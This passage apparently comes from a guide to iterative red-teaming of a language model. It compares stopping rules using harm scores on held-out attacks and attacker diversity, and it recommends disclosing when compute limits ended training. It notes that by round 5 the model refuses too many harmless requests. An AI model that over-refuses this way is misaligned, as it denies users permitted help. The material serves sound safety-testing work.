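| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 85% | 12% |

A team that tested only with the loop's attacker would stop at round 3, where the harm score is 0.06. A team using the combined rule would continue, because the harm score on other attacks is still 0.29 and the attacker has lost 40% of its variety. This team broadens the attacker, and H falls from 0.29 to 0.20 in round 4. H falls further in round 5, but the model now refuses too many harmless requests.

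If the compute limit then ends the loop, the team keeps the model from round 4 and runs the reserved attack family on it once. The team should report that the compute limit ended training and that H was still twice the target. Whether to release the model anyway depends on what it would replace and how much damage a successful attack could do.
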